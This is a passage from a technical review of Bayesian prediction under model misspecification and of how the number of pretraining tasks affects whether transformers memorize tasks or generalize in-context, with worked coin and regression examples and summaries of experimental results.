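The KL divergence of a 0.8 forecast from a true bias of 0.6 is 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2), or 0.151 bits. The predictor has this regret on every toss, however long the prompt becomes. Its total loss is 1.12 bits per toss, which is higher than the 1 bit per toss from always forecasting one half.

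Weighting the 0.8 coin by two-thirds and the 0.2 coin by one-third would give the correct forecast of 0.6. The posterior doesn't settle on those weights, because each weight is the probability that one particular coin produced the whole sequence, and the evidence increasingly favours the 0.8 coin.

When the true bias is 0.5, the log-odds have no drift and wander at random. An excess of three heads is enough to move the forecast to 0.79, and an excess of three tails moves it to 0.21. After 1,000 tosses the excess is usually much larger, so there is about a 92% chance that the forecast is within 0.003 of either 0.2 or 0.8. But the numbers of heads and tails will become equal again and again, and each time the forecast may move toward the other coin's bias. The forecast keeps swinging between two wrong values, and its average regret approaches 0.32 bits per toss.

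A uniform prior over all biases avoids both problems, because its forecast converges to 0.6 in one case and 0.5 in the other. A prior spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 also helps, even though it rules out a bias of 0.6. Its posterior concentrates near 0.5, and the lasting regret is only 0.029 bits per toss.

Feder and Urbanke tested their two coin transformers this way with a true bias of 0.4, which is equivalent to 0.6 by symmetry. After 256 tosses, the transformer trained on all biases had a regret of 0.0028 bits, the same as its exact Bayesian counterpart. The one trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 had a regret of 0.130 bits, against 0.151 for the exact predictor. That difference is roughly the effect of forecasting 0.21 instead of 0.20. Pretraining did little to constrain the network's forecast on sequences with 40% heads, because a coin of bias 0.2 produces that many heads in 256 tosses less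 than once in a trillion sequences, and the network trained on only 1.28 million.

### Which hypothesis wins

The 0.4-bit drift is the difference between two KL divergences. The 0.2 coin is 0.551 bits from the truth and the 0.8 coin is 0.151 bits from it. The same holds for any two hypotheses a and b and independent observations from a true distribution P. The expected change in the log-odds of a over b, per observation, is

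E[log P\_a(x) − log P\_b(x)] = KL(P, P\_b) − KL(P, P\_a).

By the law of large numbers, the log-likelihood ratio between two hypotheses, averaged over the examples, approaches the difference between their KL divergences from the truth. If a single hypothesis in a finite list has the smallest divergence, the posterior therefore concentrates on it as examples accumulate.

The hypothesis nearest the truth in KL divergence may not be the numerically closest one. Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.2 and the hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.5. Although 0.01 is numerically closer, its divergence is 0.62 bits, compared with 0.28 bits for 0.5, so the posterior settles on 0.5. Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the observed outcome approaches zero, so the 0.01 hypothesis incurs a large loss each time the coin lands heads. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under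 model misspecification* that, for the same reason, a few outlying observations can change which hypothesis is nearest.

Results for infinite families of hypotheses need more conditions. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of hypotheses that may have more than one member, and it need not converge to any distribution over that set. In the fair coin example, both hypotheses are equally close to the true distribution, and the posterior keeps moving between them.

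Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a more detailed result for families with a finite number of parameters. The posterior shrinks towards the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and its shape approaches a normal distribution. For independent observations, the main conditions are:

- a single parameter value minimizes the divergence
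- the prior density is continuous and positive around that value
- the log likelihood changes smoothly with the parameter, and the divergence curves upwards around its minimum
- statistical tests can tell the nearest value apart from distant ones.

In larger families, the posterior may not concentrate on the nearest hypothesis, even when the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of it. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give counterexamples and prove concentration under additional assumptions, such as that the family is compact and closed under mixing. A family closed under mixing that contained the 0.2 and 0.8 coins would also contain the 0.6 coin.

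The posterior does not reach the truth under any of these theorems. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that if the truth lies at a positive distance from the model, the posterior cannot reach it, because all of its probability stays on the model. "Model" here means the set of allowed hypotheses, and statisticians often reserve "prior" for the weights on them. Jewson explains that more data reduce the influence of poorly chosen weights but generally do not correct a wrong model.

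### Confidence without accuracy

A misspecified posterior can also be far too certain. If a coin's true bias is 0.6, odds of a trillion to one in favour of 0.8 over 0.2 mean only that 0.8 explains the tosses much better than 0.2 does. A statistician who saw 600 heads in 1,000 tosses would reject both values, but Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses in the prior.

A posterior can be overconfident even when it centres on the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the model assumes normally distributed measurements with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The true measurements are also normally distributed, but with a different standard deviation. The posterior converges to the correct mean, but its width depends on the assumed standard deviation. If the real standard deviation is 5, an interval with 95% posterior probability contains the true mean in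 only about 30% of datasets. If the real standard deviation is much smaller than assumed, the interval almost always contains the true mean. Collecting more data narrows the interval but doesn't change how often it contains the true mean.

### A bound that holds for any data

A Bayesian predictor nevertheless has a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the data came from. Let w(θ) be the prior weight of hypothesis θ, and let P\_θ(x) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence x. The predictor's own probability for x is the weighted sum

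Q(x) = Σ w(θ) P\_θ(x).

Every term is non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term: Q(x) ≥ w(θ) P\_θ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log Q(x) ≤ −log P\_θ(x) + log(1/w(θ)).

The left side is the predictor's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace this observation to 1984 papers by Dawid and Rissanen.

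The predictor's cumulative loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. With two equally likely coins, the extra loss is at most 1 bit, and with fifty it is at most 5.6 bits. These limits are the same for ten tosses or ten million, so any extra loss per toss shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

A continuous prior gives each individual bias zero weight, so bounding the extra loss takes a slightly different argument. Under the uniform prior, a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads has probability 1/[(n + 1) × C], where C is the number of ways to arrange h heads among n tosses. Any fixed coin gives all C arrangements the same probability, so it gives each at most 1/C. The predictor therefore gives the sequence at least 1/(n + 1) times the probability that the fixed coin does, and its total extra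 loss is at most log(n + 1). For 1,000 tosses, this is less than 10 bits.

In each case, the predictor's long-run average log loss is as low as that of the best hypothesis in its prior, but that loss can still be high if every hypothesis fits the data poorly. Suppose the prompt is twenty tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Both coins in the two-coin prior lose 26.4 bits on it, and so does the Bayesian predictor. Always forecasting one half would lose 20 bits, and a predictor that gave alternation high probability could lose close to nothing. A predictor with the uniform prior would not learn the pattern either, because every hypothesis in that prior treats the tosses as independent.

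This lets us test whether a trained network uses the exact Bayesian predictor for its pretraining tasks. If the network's loss on a missing task falls well below the predictor's and stays there as the prompt grows, the network is not using that predictor on that task. Later experiments show that some networks' loss does fall below the predictor's.

### When averaging helps log loss and hurts accuracy

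The bound also applies only to log loss. Grünwald and van Ommen built a regression problem in which a Bayesian predictor has excellent log loss and poor squared error. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew an input x between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to exactly zero. The best prediction for y is zero at every x.

The hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with noise of the same size at every x. They included the flat line, which had substantial prior probability, was the nearest hypothesis in KL divergence, and gave the best possible squared error. Only the assumption of constant noise was false, since half of the points had none. Yet with 100 data points, the averaged curve wiggled instead of staying flat. In the main experiments, which used independent inputs instead of powers of x, the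 posterior moved to increasingly complex hypotheses as the data grew. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the noiseless points at zero, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

Complicated curves that fit the data all pass close to the origin, where half of the points lie, and disagree elsewhere. Averaging them therefore gives a forecast that is narrow at the origin and wide away from it, which is closer to the true source than any single hypothesis with constant noise. The average has a lower log loss than the flat line, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. But its squared error is higher, because squared error depends only on the centre of the forecast, which follows the complicated curves.

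Their remedy is an α-posterior with the power, which they call η, between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts for less. Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1. In the polynomial example, a value of about 0.4 restored good predictions. They choose η from the data with a method called SafeBayes. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, instead of with the average of them all. This penalizes a posterior whose hypotheses disagree, even if their average predicts well. Across their experiments, SafeBayes had much lower squared error than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and was hardly worse when the model was right.

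Lowering η can't add a missing hypothesis to the prior. In the two-coin example with a true bias of 0.6, setting η to one half would slow the drift to 0.2 bits per toss, but the posterior would still settle on 0.8. Grünwald and van Ommen also caution that it is unclear how often the problem they describe arises in real data. The problem is still relevant to experiments on in-context regression because networks there usually train on squared error, and the log-loss bound does not directly guarantee low squared error on a task missing from the prior.

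### Six families of sources

The theory describes an exact Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke tested whether trained transformers behave the same way, including on sources outside their training family. Besides coins, they used five families of Markov chains. Each chain has a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each current token. A setting called depth controls how uneven the rows are, with greater depth putting more of the probability on a few tokens.

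In the first family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own chain with eight values. The code that links tokens to pairs is the same in every sequence. A predictor with the code built in has to learn only two 8 × 8 tables from the prompt, while one without it has to learn a 64 × 64 table. The hidden-code family has 16 tokens and uses a new code for every sequence. In the uniform-base family, the 64 rows share only their depth. In the shared-base family, all rows also put more probability on the same tokens, so observations after one token help to predict what follows another. The pooled family draws each sequence from one of the three 64-token families.

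The networks for these families ranged from two layers with about 532,000 weights to eight layers with 25.8 million. Every training sequence came from a source with newly drawn parameters. The table shows the largest gap found, in bits per token, between a network's loss and that of the exact Bayesian predictor for its training family. Where Feder and Urbanke trained two networks, it shows the worse result.

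| Family | Drawn anew for each sequence | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known code | Two 8 × 8 tables and their depths | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Hidden code | The code and two tables | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 64 rows and their depth | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | Favoured tokens, depth and rows | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |
| Pooled, first four tokens | The family and its parameters | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) |

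The hidden code was especially hard for small networks. An exact Bayesian predictor must average over about 259 million essentially different codes, and after 1,024 tokens its regret is 0.038 bits. The two-layer networks had regrets of 0.134 and 0.143 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. The eight-layer networks reached 0.040 bits, but they also had more training, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone.

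Two further tests within the training families checked that the networks used shared structure only where it exists. The first measured predictions made just after a token appeared for the first time, when the prompt contained no example of what follows it. At depth 1, after 64 tokens, the shared-base network's predictions were still 0.793 bits better than a uniform guess, compared with 0.799 for the exact predictor. The uniform-base network correctly guessed almost uniformly. Feder and Urbanke also compared a network trained on ordered sequences with one trained on shuffled copies, which preserve token frequencies but not what follows what. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, order information improved the transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits and the exact predictor's by 0.262. At depth 0, where order carries no information, modeling it made both slightly worse.

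### Scrambled labels

In their main test of misspecification, Feder and Urbanke tested the networks trained on the known code after randomly permuting the 64 token labels, with the permutation fixed throughout each sequence. The source was still a Markov chain with exactly the same amount of predictable structure. But under the training code, the two symbols in a pair no longer followed separate chains, so the source lay outside the training family.

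Write U and V for the two symbols as the training code reads them, and U′ and V′ for the next pair. The conditional entropy H(U′ | U) is the average log loss of the best possible forecast of U′ from U alone. Every hypothesis in the training family forecasts U′ from U and V′ from V separately, so its likelihood splits into two factors. The best it can do is to use the true frequencies for each symbol, with a loss of H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V). The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of these tables, and the posterior concentrates on them. A predictor that knows the source loses only H(U′, V′ | U, V). The regret therefore approaches

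R∞ = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

This is the predictive information that two separate chains cannot use. Feder and Urbanke calculated it from the test sources, without fitting anything to the networks.

| Bits per token | Depth 1 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the source is known | 4.955 | 3.108 |
| Loss of the best pair of separate chains | 5.921 | 5.345 |
| Predicted limit of the regret | 0.966 | 2.237 |
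| Exact Bayesian regret after 1,024 tokens | 1.039 | 2.299 |
| Two-layer transformer | 1.040 | 2.309 |
| Four-layer transformers | 1.034 and 1.039 | 2.300 and 2.305 |

The exact predictor is slightly above its limit because it is still estimating the tables after 1,024 tokens. With the familiar labels, the two-layer transformer's regret at depth 4 was 0.066 bits, so scrambling them raised its regret by more than 2 bits per token. At depth 1, the best pair of separate chains is barely better than a uniform guess over 64 tokens, which has a loss of 6 bits.

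The networks closely matched the exact predictor's forecasts as well as its loss. After 1,024 tokens, the KL divergence between the exact forecasts and those of the two-layer transformer was below 0.005 bits. The match was looser on shorter prompts. After 32 tokens at depth 4, regret was 0.209 bits higher than the exact predictor's for the two-layer network and about 0.062 bits higher for the four-layer networks.

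A transformer can learn to handle unfamiliar codes. The eight-layer networks trained on hidden codes did so, although with only 16 tokens. The networks in the scrambled-label test had trained on 6.4 million sequences that all used the same code, so checking the code would not have lowered their training loss.

### A source that changes halfway

In another test, the labels kept their meaning, but after 256 tokens one or both symbols switched to a new transition table, with no signal to the network. Each table was familiar on its own, but a sequence that used two in succession was outside the training family. The exact Bayesian predictor assumes that one unchanging source produced the whole sequence, so after the switch it still combines old observations with new ones.

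Because the two symbols have separate chains and separate forecasts, their KL divergences add. Changing both tables should therefore add exactly twice as much regret as changing one. At depth 4, after 1,024 tokens, changing one table raised the two-layer transformer's regret by 0.173 bits, so changing both should raise it by 0.345. The measured increase was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that treats the two symbols separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the doubling confirms only that the network kept them apart. The regret itself is better evidence of Bayesian behaviour. With both tables changed, it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the exact predictor, even though three-quarters of the prompt came from the new source.

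The coin version shows why adaptation is slow. Suppose a transformer trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 sees 128 tosses from the 0.2 coin and then 128 from the 0.8 coin. The first half moves the log-odds about 154 bits towards 0.2, and the second half moves them back at the same rate. At the end, the evidence is roughly balanced, so the exact predictor is still about as likely to forecast 0.2 as 0.8. Its expected regret at that point is 0.569 bits, close to the transformer's 0.598. After 228 tosses, however, the transformer's regret was 0.17 bits lower than the exact predictor's, on a kind of prompt that its training almost never produced.

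### Where the match should break

Feder and Urbanke expect networks to fall short of the exact predictor when they are too small or have had too little training. On the hidden code, four times as much training reduced one two-layer network's gap after 1,024 tokens only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests that its size was the limit. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits. They also expect the largest errors on prompts of intermediate length. Very short prompts leave the posterior close to the prior, and very long ones leave little doubt about the source. In between, the forecast depends on weighing the possible sources precisely, which is harder for a network to approximate. Consistent with this, the eight-layer networks' errors on the hidden code were about ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024.

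They extend the theory to language models, though they tested none. On text from outside its training family, a model's wrong assumptions should keep hurting its predictions however long the prompt is. When the source of the text changes, the model should adapt as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumes the source never changes. The second prediction is doubtful for ordinary text. Documents often change topic or speaker, so a language model's training family probably includes such changes, and a Bayesian predictor for that family would adapt faster.

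Their explanation also depends on every training sequence coming from a newly drawn source in a stable family. They argue that when pretraining data are not like this, the network has no such Bayesian predictor to imitate, and the match should break down. They cite the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, which reused a fixed list of tasks. A fixed list still has a Bayes-optimal predictor, with the list as its prior. But a network trained on a long list might instead predict as if its tasks were newly drawn each time, and would then do better than that predictor on tasks not on the list.

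## How many pretraining tasks it takes to solve unseen ones

Raventós and colleagues tested this possibility in 2023 by changing only the length of the list. With a few dozen tasks on the list, their transformer predicted much like the memorizing predictor and did badly on unlisted tasks. With tens of thousands, it solved unlisted tasks nearly as well as the best possible method. Much of the later work on unseen tasks builds on this experiment, and some of it disputes how long the change lasts.

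### Two exact formulas

The experiment used linear regression, for which both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor have exact formulas. Raventós and colleagues drew the list of M vectors, with eight weights each, from a standard Gaussian. To make a training sequence, they picked one vector w from the list at random, drew 16 random inputs x of eight numbers each, and set each target to y = w·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The inputs and noise were new every time, so the network could memorize the tasks but not the sequences. The network had eight layers and learned to predict each target from the pairs before it. Training minimized the squared error over 500,000 steps of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences.

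With the list as the prior, the posterior mean is the memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Its estimate of the weights is an average of the listed vectors:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp[−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)].

The inner sum runs over the examples in the prompt, so a listed vector counts for more the better it fits them. With the full Gaussian as the prior, the posterior mean is ridge regression:

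ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Each row of X is the input of one example, y holds the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I shrinks the estimate towards zero, but has less effect as the number of examples grows. Both predictors predict ŵ·x for a new input x.

The dMMSE and ridge estimates can differ widely, even in one dimension. Suppose the list contains only the tasks +1 and −1, the true task is 0.5, and the noise variance is again 0.25. The first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The task +1 misses this target by 0.5 and the task −1 misses it by 1.5, so their weights are in the ratio exp(−0.5) to exp(−4.5), or about 55 to 1. The dMMSE estimate is therefore (55 − 1)/(55 + 1), or about 0.96. The ridge estimate in one dimension is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), which gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

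| Estimate of a true weight of 0.5 | After one pair | After ten such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| dMMSE | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The extra examples make dMMSE more certain of the wrong task, while ridge closes in on the right one.

A longer list helps dMMSE. If the list also contained 0.6, the estimate would settle there instead of at 1. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) notes that the dMMSE estimate for any given prompt converges to the ridge estimate as the number of tasks goes to infinity. But in eight dimensions, by a rough calculation, the nearest of 32,768 listed vectors to a new one is typically about 0.9 away, a third of a typical vector's length. A network that matched ridge with a list of that size would be doing something dMMSE cannot.

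### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues tested each network on new sequences from the listed tasks and on sequences from newly drawn Gaussian vectors. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and those of each formula.

With up to about 64 tasks (2⁶), the network's error on the listed tasks closely tracked that of dMMSE, the lowest possible there, but on fresh tasks it did much worse than ridge. As the list grew beyond 64, the network moved away from dMMSE and towards ridge, and it approached ridge with far fewer tasks than dMMSE needed. It became far better than dMMSE on fresh tasks but slightly worse on the listed ones, so it no longer fully minimized its training loss.

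This drift is gradual, and by itself it might only mean that long lists take longer to learn. Raventós and colleagues therefore gave the networks more data about the same tasks, raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. For lists of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the networks' predictions away from ridge, as one would expect if more sequences per task favour memorization at any list length. For lists of 32,768 tasks or more, however, it moved them closer to ridge, on both listed and fresh tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the crossing point, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, the task diversity threshold, with diversity meaning the number of tasks.

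Doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold as doubling the batch size. Runs with batches of 128, 256 and 512 sequences behaved identically when the total number of sequences was the same, so the amount of data seems to matter here, not how it is split into steps.

This behaviour is non-Bayesian, as the paper's title calls it, only if the prior is the list of pretraining tasks. Past the threshold, the network predicts like the Bayes-optimal predictor for the Gaussian that the list was drawn from. Raventós and colleagues also tried drawing the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that ridge regression was no longer optimal. Using a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks as the reference, they found a threshold in the same range, so the behaviour is not simply a preference for ridge regression.

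They also tested how the network changed on tasks along paths between known ones. They blended two listed vectors in varying proportions and rescaled each blend to the average length of the two, since a plain average of two random vectors would be unusually short. The middle of such a path is far from both known tasks. With 32 tasks on the list, the network's error matched that of dMMSE along the whole path. With 1,024, the network beat dMMSE in the middle but was still worse than ridge. With 32,768, it was as good as ridge even in the middle. In a similar comparison without noise, Goddard and colleagues found that transformers also matched dMMSE when trained on few tasks and beat it when trained on many.

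### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained a larger network on problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions to see how the threshold depends on dimension. They gave it twice as many examples as dimensions and raised the noise variance in proportion, to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension in each case. The researchers describe this growth as approximately linear. But they tested only three dimensions, and the numbers of tasks they tried differed by factors of two, so the growth could be somewhat faster or slower than linear.

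The results rule out that the number of pretraining tasks the network needs grows with dimension as fast as the number dMMSE would need. For most new task vectors to lie within a third of the typical vector length from some pretraining vector, there must be about 33,000 pretraining vectors in 8 dimensions, but about 2 × 10¹⁶ in 32. With about a million pretraining tasks (2²⁰), dMMSE therefore differed more and more from ridge as the dimension rose, while the network's distance from ridge hardly changed.

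Some theory also points to linear growth. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved a simplified attention model in which the number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension, and found a sharp transition from memorizing to generalizing. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the transition comes at one task per dimension, even when the pretraining tasks vary more in some directions than in others, and does not depend on the distribution of the test tasks. However, one task per dimension is far below 2,000. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention cannot express the memorizing predictor, so these models leave out a solution that a full transformer can learn.

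Weight decay and network size also shift the threshold. The threshold fell consistently as Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, by a factor of 1,000. But past the threshold, stronger decay also left the networks further from ridge. A smaller transformer, with four layers and vectors half as wide, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this small network deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the larger one had no effect. This suggests that a network with more capacity can memorize more tasks, at least up to a point.

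### Undertraining

A network with many pretraining tasks might memorize them all if it trained for longer. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training the small transformer for two million steps of 512 sequences each, four times as long as before, and found that the threshold did not change.

They also argued from the course of training that undertraining does not explain the threshold. When the list of pretraining tasks was short, the network's distance from ridge fell at first, then rose as the network moved towards dMMSE. The training step at which the distance was smallest grew in proportion to M^0.47, so each doubling of the list delayed this turning point by a factor of about 1.4. If undertraining explained the threshold, longer lists should follow the same trend. They did up to 1,024 tasks, but beyond that the distance kept falling until the end of the run, well after the predicted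 turning point.

For each list length, they also averaged the weights of two small networks, one trained on that list and one trained on unlimited tasks. With about 8,192 tasks or more, the averaged network's training loss was almost as low as that of the two originals, but with shorter lists it was much higher. Networks trained on long lists had evidently learned nearly the same solution as a network that never saw a task twice.

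None of this proves they would stay there if training continued. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were finite and that the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, shrank to zero by the end. Such small adjustments would make a late shift towards dMMSE difficult.

A shortage of data is a less likely explanation. In Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, the tasks are topics, each with its own word frequencies. A general predictor emerges first, and a specialised one takes over once the training tokens outnumber the parameters that describe the topics, so any apparent threshold in the number of topics depends on the amount of data. A list of 32,768 regression tasks has about 262,000 parameters, and the main network was trained on about two billion pairs. If the same comparison applies to regression, an ideal learner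 would have had ample data to memorize the list, though gradient descent could still have been too slow.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the conclusion itself. They examined regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks that still solved new tasks after 100,000 steps. Their predictions were getting closer to ridge, as Raventós and colleagues would expect, but they were approaching dMMSE faster. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that such networks would probably turn away from ridge too, though perhaps only after a very long time. This is an extrapolation, and their own results give some reason for caution. With a constant learning rate, the shift towards dMMSE often levelled off early. Lowering the rate during training could prevent this, but small changes, such as a longer warm-up, could undo the benefit.

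Experiments with Markov chains suggest that both sides may be right, for lists of different lengths. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on fixed lists of ten-state chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never learned to estimate an unfamiliar chain's transition probabilities from the prompt. With more, it learned to do so, but lost the ability if training continued long enough. Gibson and colleagues expect the ability to last only above about 7,000 chains, where the network can no longer store them all. They estimated this upper limit from how steeply the time before memorization rose as the list grew, and did not observe it directly.

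Carroll and colleagues investigated why their regression networks never moved away from ridge regression when trained on more than a certain number of tasks, but they reached no firm conclusion. The possible causes they list include limited capacity, undertraining and a loss of the ability to keep learning. The threshold is therefore well supported for the training lengths researchers have tried, but nobody has shown that it would hold under unlimited training.

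### Blurred memory

The network might also solve new tasks because it stores the pretraining tasks imprecisely. If it represents each task vector as a fuzzy region instead of an exact point, its prior covers the gaps between tasks, and its posterior can concentrate on a vector outside the pretraining set.

If the tasks +1 and −1 in the one-dimensional example are replaced with two Gaussians of variance 0.25 centred on the same values, the posterior mean is 0.63 instead of 0.96 after one pair, and 0.54 instead of 1 after ten. The new prior gives the true task, 0.5, positive density, so enough examples would bring the estimate arbitrarily close to it.

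Raventós and colleagues built this predictor for their eight-dimensional problem, with one round Gaussian bump for each listed task. They searched for the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks, an advantage the network did not have during training. The smoothed predictor did better than plain dMMSE, but the transformer did better than both with 8,192 or more tasks. This rules out a memory made of round, equally wide bumps. A memory that blurs tasks unevenly, or merges neighbouring ones, could in principle do better.

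### What counts as new in these tests

The tasks that Raventós and colleagues call "fundamentally new" came from the same Gaussian as the pretraining tasks, and their prompts used the same kinds of inputs and noise. The blends along the paths between pretraining tasks also stay in the same region, since their lengths are typical of that Gaussian. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover a distribution from a finite sample of it, but it does not test tasks from regions the distribution doesn't cover.

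The numerical thresholds also don't carry over to language models. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. They do draw the practical lesson that when there are too few pretraining tasks, more data on those tasks can make a network worse at new ones.

### Replications

The shift from dMMSE to ridge has been easy to reproduce, but the number of pretraining tasks it takes varies widely. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), a concurrent study, used the same regression problem with a slightly shorter prompt. Carroll and colleagues used a two-layer transformer and half the noise variance.

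| Eight-dimensional regression | Close to dMMSE up to | Close to ridge from |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | 64 tasks | 32,768 tasks |
| *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* | 64 tasks | 4,096 tasks |
| Carroll and colleagues | 128 tasks | 362 tasks |

The studies differ in network, training and how closely a network must match ridge regression to count as solving unseen tasks, so their figures do not measure a single constant. In both replications, networks pretrained on an intermediate number of tasks came close to ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it.

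The Bayesian Prism study extended the result from lists of weight vectors to lists of function classes. Each class used its own set of 10 terms from the 55 squares and products of ten inputs, and its functions could have any weights on those terms. A transformer trained on only a few classes did poorly on functions built from other sets of terms. As the number of classes grew, its performance on unseen sets approached that of a network trained on all possible sets. There are about 29 billion such sets, and the longest list in the experiment had 5,000.

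The effect does not require attention or regression. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found the same transition in plain feed-forward networks, although the transformer needed somewhat fewer tasks to reach it. Wurgaft and colleagues found it consistently in regression, classification, and predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn.

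Near the threshold, whether a network learns the general method can depend on chance. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different random seeds, each on 94 Markov chains from the same distribution. Some learned the method fairly early, and the others did not learn it during the run. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, report a similar split in classification. Estimates of the threshold can therefore be wrong if they rely on a single run for each number of pretraining tasks.

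### The number of tasks or their shape

The most recent qualification is that the number of tasks may be a proxy for how the list of tasks differs from a Gaussian. The tasks +1 and −1 have mean zero and variance one, like a standard Gaussian. A learner that used only these two statistics and made the best estimate linear in the targets would arrive at the ridge formula. After the first pair it would estimate 0.4, even though it had trained on only two tasks. To memorize the tasks, it has to use finer differences between the list and a Gaussian, such as the average fourth power of the weights, which is 1 for the list and 3 for the Gaussian.

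Turnbull and Simon tested this idea with a network whose internal features were random and fixed, so training changed only how it combined them. They used a three-dimensional problem with four tasks, represented by vectors at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. With 96 examples in the prompt, the network solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had not memorized the four tasks after a billion training sequences.

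Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on the eight-dimensional problem with 256 tasks. They adjusted every task list to have a mean of zero and equal variance in all directions, so the lists differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for an exact Gaussian but departs from zero by chance in any random sample. When they left the fourth cumulant at its usual size, the transformer approached ridge and later memorized the tasks. Reducing it to 0.3 times that size delayed memorization, and removing it kept the network close to ridge for the whole run.

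Every list had 256 tasks, so the number of tasks cannot explain these differences. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the outcome depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, longer lists were also more Gaussian, because a larger random sample more closely resembles the Gaussian it was drawn from. The transformer evidence so far covers one list length and one family of tasks. Lists without a fourth cumulant also still differ from a Gaussian in higher-order statistics, and Turnbull and Simon's theory implies that a network could eventually use these statistics to memorize the tasks, but only much later in training.

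## Why training favours the general method, and can later abandon it

A network that solves unlisted tasks loses some accuracy on the listed ones. By the loss identity, the memorizing predictor, whose prior is the list, has the lowest possible pretraining loss. Yet networks trained on long lists end up near the generalizing predictor, and networks trained on lists of intermediate length often approach it and then move away. An explanation has to account for why networks approach a predictor with a higher loss, and why some later move away from it even though the training data has not changed.

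The saving from memorizing can be small. For Feder and Urbanke's two coins, it was less than 0.01 bits per toss. It is usually even smaller with a longer list, because a longer list more closely resembles the distribution it came from.

### An ability that fades with training

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that a network can lose the general method even when that method is enough to solve every training example. They used 20 drawings of each of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labelled drawings and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching drawing in the prompt or recall it from its weights.

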